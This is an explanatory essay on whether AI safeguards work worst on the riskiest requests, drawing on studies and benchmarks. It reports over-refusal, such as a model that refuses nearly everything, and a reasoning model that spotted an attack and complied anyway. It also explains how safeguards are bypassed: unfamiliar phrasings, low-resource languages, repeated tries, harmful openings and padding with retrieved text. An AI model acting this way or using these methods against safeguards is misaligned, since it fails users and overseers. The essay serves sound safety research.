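# Whether AI safeguards work least where risk is highest

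## What risk, effect and targeting mean for an AI safeguard

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do harm. Developers therefore train the models further to give less harmful answers, and add separate filters that can block a request or a reply. These safeguards work better on some inputs than on others. It is an open question whether they work worst on the riskiest inputs, and whether concentrating protection on those inputs makes things better or worse.

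Safety scores are mostly reported as a single average, which cannot show whether safeguards work least where risk is highest. The score is usually the unsafe-response rate, the share of responses that a judge (sometimes a person, more often another language model) marks as violating a safety standard. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for eleven openly available models on prompts covering 84 kinds of risk. Three of the models had similar overall rates, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on prompts about radiological and nuclear matters ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Of the three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate on suicide and self-harm and the lowest on weapons of mass destruction and explosives. Older results also varied widely around the average. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reported an average of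 73.2% safe responses over ten domains, with a standard deviation of 26 points, and twelve of the twenty models scored 100% in at least one domain.

A model can also have a low unsafe-response rate because it refuses nearly everything. Li and colleagues suspect this is partly why GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had low rates throughout their tests. In most categories, the model scored below 1.5 out of 3 for usefulness.

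Subgroup evaluation, which reports results separately for each kind of input or user, shows where unsafe responses remain. It does not show how much the safeguard contributed, since a category can have a low rate of unsafe responses because the model would seldom have given them even without the safeguard.

### How a safeguard acts on a request

Part of the protection is built into a language model before anyone uses it, through safety fine-tuning, which is further training to make the model's answers less harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to favour highly rated answers. Refusal training is the part of safety fine-tuning that teaches a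 model to decline harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters that produce every other answer, so there is no separate check when a request arrives.

This kind of protection can fail during training, because human raters make mistakes and sometimes reward an answer that merely pleases them. It can also fail in use, when a request looks unlike the training examples and the model treats it as harmless. Developers try to close such gaps by training on known attacks. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers tend to move first.

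A guardrail is a filter, separate from the model, that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. It is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. An input guardrail reads the request before the model does, and an output guardrail reads the finished answer before the user does. Either can let harmful text through or stop a harmless request. Over-refusal includes both a guardrail stopping a harmless request and the model itself declining one. Li and colleagues compared four ready-made safety classifiers with human verdicts on 236 responses. Agreement ranged from 69% to 87%, so even the best classifier was wrong about one time in eight.

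Guardrails also protect against only some misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that developers may build a monitoring model to catch only one category of malicious request, which leaves other categories much less protected. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, anyone who runs a copy can switch the guardrail off.

Many commercial systems stack these layers, so a harmful request has to get past an input guardrail, then the model's own training, then an output guardrail. The stack helps more when the layers miss different requests. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, 1% get through both. If the same unusual requests defeat both, 10% get through, because the second layer stops none of the requests the first one missed.

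### Four things that "high risk" can mean

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Writers on AI safety often use "high risk" to mean only high probability, only high severity, or something else.

Baseline risk is the probability of an unsafe response to an input when the safeguard under study is absent, regardless of how severe the harm would be. For example, a request for the full lyrics of a current pop song has high baseline risk, though the harm is only a small copyright infringement. Models readily comply with such requests without being tricked, even after safety fine-tuning. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that copyright requests drew full compliance 45.9% of the time, more than any other category in a set of 876 harmful prompts.

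Severity is how much harm an unsafe response could do, whatever its probability. A parent who asks how much of a fever medicine to give a toddler will usually get a sound answer, with or without a safeguard, but a wrong one could kill the child. Test results can also rank a risk differently by probability and by severity. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety tests, sorted responses to adversarial questions into seven risk categories. Illegal activity had the lowest average unsafe-response rate, 18.27%, but the highest rate of violations that a reader could readily act on, 13.28%.

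Adversarial pressure is the effort someone puts into getting an unsafe response despite the safeguards. It depends more on what the person does than on the topic. For example, a teenager who spends an evening trying to get a homework chatbot to say a rude word applies a lot of pressure, but the result would do almost no harm. Researchers have begun to measure this effort in computing and time. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) records how much computing an attack needs before the risk of an unsafe response reaches 50%, while the AI Security Institute counts the hours its expert testers need to find an attack that works across many requests.

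The fourth use describes people. A "high-risk user" may be someone who might harm others or someone who is in danger, such as a person in a suicidal crisis. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention a similar ambiguity in criminal justice, where risk scores mostly predict the harm that individuals may do but could also predict the harm that institutions do to them. The difference matters for an AI safeguard because a curt refusal that succeeds against a would-be poisoner may fail someone in despair, whose message may contain no forbidden request.

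### The conditional effect

To learn what a safeguard does for one kind of input, one has to compare two states of the same system. The conditional effect of a safeguard on inputs of kind *x* is

effect(*x*) = unsafe-response rate on *x* without the safeguard − unsafe-response rate on *x* with it.

A positive number means protection, zero means none, and a negative number means the safeguard makes matters worse. Statisticians call the general form of this quantity the conditional average treatment effect.

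Some invented figures show how targeting differs from an average score. Suppose 90% of requests are ordinary, and a safeguard cuts their unsafe-response rate from 10% to 1%. The other 10% are riskier, and the safeguard cuts their rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls from 17% to 6.9%, but riskier requests still get unsafe responses 60% of the time. The safeguard lowers the rate by more percentage points for riskier requests than for ordinary ones (20 against 9), but it removes a smaller share of their unsafe responses (25% against 90%). A claim about where protection is "weakest" therefore needs a stated scale.

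In medicine, researchers cannot make this comparison directly, because a patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody sees the other outcome. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Liu and colleagues set out the assumptions researchers need to estimate the unseen outcome. With an AI system, a tester can in principle see both outcomes by sending the same prompt through both versions.

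Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, did the same subtraction for a safety instruction, which is neither fine-tuning nor a guardrail. Four leading models each answered 300 clinical questions twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to list the missing evidence and hold back a firm diagnosis where the evidence fell short. The share of answers that were confident without good grounds fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. Of the 1,200 pairs of answers, 348 went from unsafe to safe and 52 went from safe to unsafe.

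The effect was 31.6 points for questions stripped of clinical detail and 6.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for complete case descriptions. The complete cases had started from a rate of 64%, so a high starting rate did not bring a large benefit. Part of that 64% is probably false alarms, since a firm diagnosis is often right when the information is complete, and clinicians who reviewed a sample found that the automated judge flagged nearly half of the answers they considered safe. The study also has a single author, who works at a company, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about medicine.

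Comparing the two versions is complicated because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused on one run and answered on the next. Larsen gave those 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 settings of the random process. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for between 18% and 28% of the prompts. For one of the models, a single run matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time when all settings were pooled, and Larsen recommends ten runs in that case. A tester who compares only one answer from each version will mistake some of this noise for an effect, and some of Afrasyab's 52 reversals may be noise too.

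The judge adds its own error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve differently worded instructions, and the measured harmful-response rate of one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. If a judge overcounts by the same number of points on both versions, the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Often, though, the error differs between versions. When Afrasyab had a second judge score the same answers, the overall effect shrank from 24.7 points to 13.1. Li and colleagues partly remedy this by giving the judge a separate checklist for every prompt, which raised its agreement with human raters from 87% to 95%.

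The largest obstacle is access to a version of the model without the safeguard. A developer can switch off a guardrail and rerun a test in an afternoon, but safety fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the version without it is rarely public. Outsiders therefore have to use substitutes. The AI Security Institute compares what its attacks extract with the output of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. *Risk Under Pressure* uses a rare public pair, the small model Qwen3-4B and a sibling with additional safety training. Most published tests have no second version for comparison, so they measure the risk that remains, not the conditional effect.

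There are three views on what a full set of such comparisons would show. One is that protection is weakest where risk is highest. Another is that protection is strongest where the harm would be most severe. The third is that the answer depends on how one measures risk and effect. The first two could both be true of the same system, because "risk" in the first usually means baseline risk or adversarial pressure, while the second is about the severity of harm.

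### Targeting, and what would count as backfiring

Targeting means giving an intervention to some cases and not others, or giving some cases more of it. Although software costs little to copy, AI developers have reasons to target safeguards, because guardrails use extra computing, expert testers have limited hours, and tightening a safeguard risks more over-refusal. The AI Security Institute found that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into them, and hardly at all on how capable the model was. It also observes that protection has fewer drawbacks in areas with few legitimate uses, because a strict filter there blocks fewer harmless requests.

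Risk-based targeting gives an intervention to the cases with the highest baseline risk, while benefit-based targeting gives it to the cases where its estimated effect is largest. The two rules agree if the riskiest cases also gain most, which has to be tested empirically. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) found only a noisy link between baseline risk and treatment effect in five randomised trials from other fields.

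Suppose a developer can add a guardrail to only one of two equally common kinds of request. It would lower the unsafe-response rate from 60% to 58% on the first kind and from 20% to 5% on the second. A developer who targets by risk would choose the first, because its rate is higher, and prevent two unsafe responses per hundred requests. One who targets by benefit would choose the second and prevent fifteen. Severity can reverse that choice, because if an unsafe response of the first kind does ten times the damage, preventing two of them does more good than preventing fifteen of the second kind. A sensible version of benefit-based targeting therefore has to count harm prevented. A developer who puts the most serious requests first may be following it, provided the safeguard works on them.

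According to Sharma and Wilder, risk-based targeting remains popular in social programmes because an agency can estimate baseline risk from records it already holds, whereas estimating benefit properly takes an experiment. AI developers are in a similar position. They can use any benchmark to find where their current system fails most often, but to find where the next safeguard would help most, they have to build it and test the system with and without it.

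A targeted safeguard backfires when it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. One that has no effect on its target has wasted effort but has not backfired. The clearest case of backfiring is a negative conditional effect on the targeted inputs themselves. A safeguard can also backfire by reducing unsafe responses on its target but increasing them elsewhere by enough to outweigh the gain. Over-refusal is harder to classify, since nearly every safeguard blocks some harmless answers and most people would accept losing a few. It counts as backfiring when the loss to the people denied those answers is greater than the harm the safeguard prevents. In Afrasyab's test, the cautious instruction cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's overconfident answers by 30 points, but it also cut the model's correct answers by 58 points on cases that did have a known diagnosis.

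## The view that safeguards protect least where risk is highest

The argument for this view is that developers build safeguards around the harmful requests they have collected or can imagine, so the safeguards work well on requests of that kind. But someone who means harm will respond to a refusal by trying something different. A good average score is therefore poor evidence of how well a safeguard stops the users who pose the most risk, because the score comes mainly from requests that a determined person would abandon after one try.

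Three mechanisms would make safeguards protect least where risk is highest. Safeguards work less well on inputs unlike their training examples, users who intend harm look for inputs that get past them, and harmless surrounding text can make the warning signs in a dangerous request harder to detect.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

The weakness on unfamiliar inputs is usually called mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A language model's safety fine-tuning uses far fewer and less varied examples than its initial training, so the model has many abilities that the safety examples never exercised. It can competently answer a request that draws on one of those abilities, even if it would refuse the same request in plain English.

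Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the strongest models of early 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had had the chance to train against them, and found attacks that worked on all 32. The attacks changed the form of the requests but not what they asked for, so covering a subject in training was not enough to protect against requests in an unfamiliar form.

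"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) argues that making models larger will not by itself fix the failures of safety training. A more capable model can handle more kinds of input, so the gap between what it can do and what its safety training covers widens unless that training expands to match. The paper calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

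In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked at which parts of an answer safety fine-tuning changes. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. They compared the original versions of two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the safety fine-tuned chat versions. On 330 harmful instructions, the original Llama model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the chat version 0%. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

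To find where in the answer the difference lay, they fed both versions the same harmful answer and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token at every position *k*:

D(*k*) = Σ p_chat(token) × log [p_chat(token) / p_original(token)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is summed over all possible next tokens, is zero when the two versions agree and grows as they move apart. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal and had changed little about how they behaved later in the answer. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once a harmful answer was under way, the chance that the chat versions would continue it rose quickly from near zero to more than half.

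The way developers train models explains how this can happen. People write example refusals that refuse from the start, so the examples don't show a model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from ratings of answers it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening that could lower its rating, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, the models resisted several common attacks better.

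Later work has refined this picture but not overturned it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm becomes easier to detect in a model's internal state as a harmful answer continues, and that a simple classifier can detect it at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The signal therefore persists deep into an answer, even when the model does not refuse. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing in models that write out their reasoning. In roughly a third of the cases where a model with visible reasoning was safe on one version of a request and unsafe on another, it identified the attack in its reasoning and complied anyway.

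*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. In its own design, the model assesses the request and commits to a decision before it answers, and the effect of training is spread across that assessment instead of being concentrated in the opening words. This should make the refusal harder to bypass, provided the assessment is reliable on unfamiliar requests. Mismatched generalisation also persists. In a small test by a security company, described in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) raised attack success on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from one of seven harm categories (14.3%) to five (71.4%).

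### Guardrails on prompts they had not seen

Guardrails are also trained on examples, and their developers can easily use the same public collections that testers later use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried to measure how much this inflates their test scores. Young tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts spanning 21 attack categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Each guardrail's accuracy was the share of prompts it correctly blocked or allowed.

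Young reports that all ten guardrails did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, and gives exact figures for nine. But about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, against 7% of the new ones, and most of these guardrails handle harmless prompts well. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns below correct for this difference by using Young's totals to estimate the share of harmful prompts each guardrail caught. The estimates are ranges because they allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

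| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Fall in points | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
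| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The correction makes a large difference to some guardrails and almost none to others. Nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop comes from the mix of prompts, because it catches only about a fifth of harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects worse detection, since it catches nine in ten harmful prompts from the public collections but about a third of the new ones. The three guardrails that did best on public prompts lost the most on this measure, while four of the weaker ones lost little or nothing. Someone choosing a guardrail by its public score would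 therefore pick one of those whose scores are least informative about new attacks.

There are few new prompts, and Young puts the margin of error on them at 8.2 points. They were also created for the same study that tested them, which Young acknowledges may favour styles of attack that were expected to succeed. Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts but cannot show it, since a guardrail would also do worse on the new prompts if they were harder. They may well be harder, but a real attacker would also choose hard prompts.

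Young also found that two models sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it, Nemotron Safety 8B in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the content the models should have blocked. The smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones, which fits Wei and colleagues' warning that scale alone will not fix safety.

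### Differences between languages

Testers can separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of severity by sending the same request in English and in Swahili. Models learn mostly from English text, and far less text is available in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. If unfamiliarity weakens safeguards, the safeguards should fail more often in these languages.

Early studies mostly found that safeguards were weaker in lower-resource languages, where training examples are scarce. One of them, by Shen and colleagues (2024), comes close to comparing models with and without a safeguard, which is the comparison needed to show whether the safeguard itself does less in those languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that safety fine-tuning often improved models' behaviour more in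 high-resource languages than in lower-resource ones.

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, models were not always less safe in low-resource languages than in English. They gave 315 prompts, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations (a model plus its settings for how randomly it picks words) and repeated every prompt ten times. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the older work. But 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in the low-resource languages, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

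Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gave harmless replies by accident because it misunderstood the Bengali, and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of its safe responses. They also found a reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, this time involving fewer Grok models and some GPT models. They have no explanation of the mechanism.

To look beneath these averages, they borrowed a model that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question:

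P(safe response) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here σ turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts that robustness for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

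The results for τ support the view more than the raw averages do. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the largest values of τ were more often about physical matters such as theft and weapons than about abstract ones such as discrimination. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation, though it accounted for some extreme cases.

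Lee and colleagues, who work mainly at the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, compared English with Korean on 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. On attack prompts, most of the 14 models did less harm in Korean, by about 10 points on a severity-weighted scale from 0 to 100. Some of that gap arose because the attacks had been refined on American models and became less effective when translated. When they replaced the attacks with plain requests, the average gap shrank to 0.9 points. Five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five open ones complied 6 points more often. The added caution in Korean also extended to harmless requests, with some models refusing up to about twice as many as in English.

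The evidence that safeguards work better in English is more consistent for guardrails. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests them on African languages, found that every family of guardrail scored highest in English. The best scored 98.56 out of 100 in English on F1, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. *UbuntuGuard* warns that such English scores do not carry over to low-resource languages.

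Even the language a policy is written in can change how a guardrail scores an answer. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a small Mozilla test by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, used 30 asylum questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three guardrails scored chatbots' answers against a written policy in English and against a Farsi version with the same meaning. Glider's two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. FlowJudge's scores almost never differed that much, but it was lenient with nearly every answer, so its consistency may not mean much. It also overrated Farsi answers by more than English ones.

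### Users who keep trying

The second mechanism is that people search for unfamiliar prompts, so unfamiliarity matters more than it would if these prompts came up at random. A benchmark normally gives each prompt equal weight, but a person who wants a harmful answer can ignore every refusal and use the one attempt that succeeds.

Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it holds 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is

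1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A safeguard that works 99% of the time against casual users, who give up after one refusal, fails more often than not against users who keep trying.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that the safeguard always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the other 99. The average failure rate is still 1%, but repeating a request 100 times changes nothing, so the chance of getting past the safeguard stays at 1%. In an intermediate case, the safeguard might fail 10% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest. Over 100 tries, it would fail at least once on nearly all of that vulnerable tenth, so the overall chance would be about 10%. Any variation in how vulnerable requests are lowers the figure below 63%, because extra tries add nothing for requests on which the safeguard always fails or never does.

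Real models lie between these cases. In Larsen's repeated runs, the verdict changed for only a minority of harmful prompts, so repetition helps an attacker on some requests and not on others. Qi and colleagues connect this kind of failure to shallow alignment, since a chance departure from the usual refusal in the first few tokens can be enough to produce a harmful response. The minority may be larger in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that responses varied more over ten repeats and more prompts sat near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Robust models also tended to sit closer to that boundary than Grok, which failed more consistently. A low average failure rate on a single try may therefore understate how much harmful content an attacker can get from a robust model over many tries.

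Attackers, however, can learn from each refusal, so their tries are not independent and later ones are more likely to succeed. If a safeguard's failure rate is 1% for the first fifty tries and 3% for the next fifty, the chance of at least one success rises to about 87%. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences tested against attackers who adapted to them did far worse than their designers had first claimed.

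Developers can also limit repeated attempts. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time and the company suspends an account after ten refused requests, a user has about a 10% chance of getting past the safeguard, compared with 63% over 100 attempts. The user can still try again by opening another account. A company cannot limit attempts on a model whose parameters people have downloaded, because it never sees the requests.

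### Harmless text around a harmful request

A guardrail assesses a request together with any other text that comes with it. Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and adds them to the user's question so that the model can draw on them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether adding harmless documents changes a guardrail's assessment.

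They gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful queries, each once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. Three of the guardrails were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models set up as guardrails. The passages had no bearing on whether a query was harmful, so a reliable guardrail should have classified each query the same way both times.

On average, the verdict flipped for 10.9% of queries, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guardrail. About 72% of the flips went from right to wrong, and the share of harmful queries that guardrails passed as safe rose by about 7 percentage points. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama versions, flipped most often. When the guardrails checked models' answers instead of users' queries, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. In a hand-checked sample of 150 of these flips, 64% were for the worse.

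She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless queries of the kind that guardrails often block by mistake. Input verdicts flipped about 14% of the time, but here only a third of the flips were errors and the rest were corrections. Wikipedia text seems to push guardrails towards "safe" whatever the user has asked. This reduces false alarms on harmless queries but makes guardrails miss more harmful ones, where more is at stake.

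Adding one passage accounted for most of the flipped verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. Related passages usually flipped more verdicts than random ones did, though not for every guardrail. Two simple fixes did not solve the problem. More reasoning effort cut gpt-oss-120B's flips by only 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors.

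Dilution can happen without an attacker. Most people whose questions come with documents attached are using ordinary products normally, and long conversations with distressed users raise a similar concern. The finding shows that safeguards weaken under ordinary conditions, but not that they weaken particularly for the most dangerous requests.

### Whether the unfamiliar inputs are the risky ones

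That link is what the whole argument needs. Poor performance on unfamiliar inputs supports the view only if risky inputs are more often unfamiliar than other inputs are. For any kind of request, the failure rate is

failure rate = *u* × (rate on unfamiliar inputs) + (1 − *u*) × (rate on familiar inputs),

where *u* is the share of such requests that are unfamiliar. Suppose a safeguard fails on 40% of unfamiliar inputs and 2% of familiar ones, and that a fifth of minor harmful requests are unfamiliar. It then fails on 9.6% of the minor requests. If half of the gravest requests are unfamiliar, it fails on 21% of those. If only one in twenty is, it fails on 3.9%. The same weakness can thus leave grave requests either worse or better protected than minor ones, and none of these studies measured the share that decides it.

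When "risk" means adversarial pressure, safeguards almost automatically protect least where risk is highest. Attackers move towards inputs that a safeguard handles badly, so unfamiliar inputs come under the most pressure. Wei and colleagues' results support this view, as do Young's results for the better guardrails and the fact that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. The objections concern the size of the effect.

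Safeguards can work well on requests with a very high baseline risk, meaning those that an unprotected model would usually answer. The original Llama 2 and Gemma models gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests most of the time, while their chat versions gave almost none. The chat versions differ in more than safety fine-tuning, but the reduction is still very large.

The evidence on severity is mixed. General-purpose safeguards fail to flag some grave situations because they look unremarkable. Pakzad and Nissani give the example of a chatbot that advises a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. This advice would pass most safety policies, but it could expose the person to arrest or deportation. Developers may also have few training examples of rare hazards.

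However, most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. A question in Javanese about how to store rice is very different from the examples used to train safeguards, but it endangers no one. Developers also know which subjects worry them most and can collect examples of those, which would make plainly worded requests about nerve agents some of the best represented inputs in a safeguard's training.

An attacker could still put that request in an unfamiliar form. How well this works for nerve agents compared with shoplifting depends partly on whether a model uses one mechanism to refuse all harmful requests or separate mechanisms for different subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harm generally refuse the others, which suggests a largely shared mechanism, though the pattern was weaker on their second set of prompts. If the mechanism is mostly shared, a form of request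 that gets past it on a minor subject should often get past it on a grave one. A guardrail built only for the grave subject could still stop the request, but finding out how often it does requires testing it under attack for each hazard.

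## The view that safeguards protect most where the harm would be gravest

Developers know which harms would be worst and can focus mostly on preventing them. A chatbot that helps someone spread a deadly virus could contribute to thousands of deaths, while one that writes a cruel limerick only embarrasses its developer. People who hold this view can accept that safeguards work poorly on unfamiliar inputs, because they expect developers to have made the gravest subjects familiar. Most failures would then involve lesser harms.

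Clear rules should help too. People who rate a model's answers will agree more readily that a recipe for nerve gas is unacceptable than on whether a joke is hateful, so training on nerve gas is more consistent. Strictness also does less harm on subjects with few legitimate uses, as the AI Security Institute pointed out, whereas a very strict filter for insults would block novelists and people asking how to respond to one.

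### What developer effort achieves

If effort determines how strong a safeguard is, models from the same company should differ according to how much protection the company gave them. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found large differences of this kind. They gave 52 models 398 biology prompts that a public chatbot should refuse, and ran each prompt ten times. The gravest tier, with 249 prompts, covered knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. The other 149 concerned research that has legitimate uses but could be misused.

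Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Eight versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's larger models, refused more than 90% of the time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the time, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to extra protections that Anthropic applied to its most capable models.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro allows a closer comparison, because the same model was tested twice within weeks. It refused 45.5% of the prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July. None of the May refusals came from Google's own filter, but nearly all of the July ones did. The share of harmless biology questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. This is close to a test of one system with and without a filter, though Google may have changed the model as well. Over the same period, refusals fell by 15 points for OpenAI's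 GPT-5.5 and by 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20, so safeguards can also weaken, though not necessarily because companies put less effort into them.

These results show that effort can protect a grave subject, but not that grave subjects are better protected than minor ones, since all 398 prompts were about risky biology. Comparing the two tiers gives only weak evidence that models refuse graver prompts more reliably. Every model refused the same ten prompts in at least seven out of ten runs, and nine of those prompts came from the graver tier. But that tier made up 63% of the set, so ten prompts picked at random would include about six from it on average, and nine or more about 6% of the time.

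### The Poly-Guard benchmark

A better test would cover harms of very different severity and put the safeguards under attack. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) is such a test for guardrails. It is based on rules that institutions had already written, because earlier benchmarks mostly relied on lists of risks that each research group had drawn up for itself.

An automated agent collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. These included platform rules, bar association guidance and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted over 1,000 rules from the documents and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories.

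Kang and colleagues next had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke each rule. They used a further prompt to turn each example into a harmless version with as few changes as possible, so that a guardrail could not succeed merely by reacting to sensitive words. The examples included statements, questions, instructions and whole conversations. The finished set has more than 100,000 items.

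They ran 19 guardrails on it, including products from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and scored each one mainly by F1, which *UbuntuGuard* also used. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 runs from 0 to 1. On social media, the guardrails averaged 0.701 for precision and 0.479 for recall, so on average they missed more than half of the unsafe items. A guardrail with that precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.57.

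Before any attack, some results fit the view. Fourteen of the 19 guardrails had their highest F1 in cybersecurity, which covers malware and attacks on computer systems. Scores also varied greatly within the set based on Instagram's policies, where the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. That gap could reflect severity, since hate speech is arguably more serious, or the amount of training data, since hate speech is one of the oldest subjects in content moderation and has far more examples to train on.

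Meta's Llama Guard improved unevenly over four versions. Across 23 categories on the Instagram set, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. The largest gains were in neglected areas such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and slipped to 0.734 in the fourth. Gains were only modest or inconsistent for child sexual exploitation, one of the gravest categories, perhaps because Meta had worked on it from the start.

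Meta owns Instagram, so its guardrail, Llama Guard, was getting better at detecting violations of its own company's rules. On the examples based on the EU AI Act, Llama Guard's F1 fell from 0.478 in the second version to 0.053 in the fourth, and the fourth version caught fewer than 4% of the violations. Effort evidently makes a guardrail better at catching the harms its developer chooses to cover, and those are the gravest harms only if the developer ranks them that way.

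### Prohibited practices under attack

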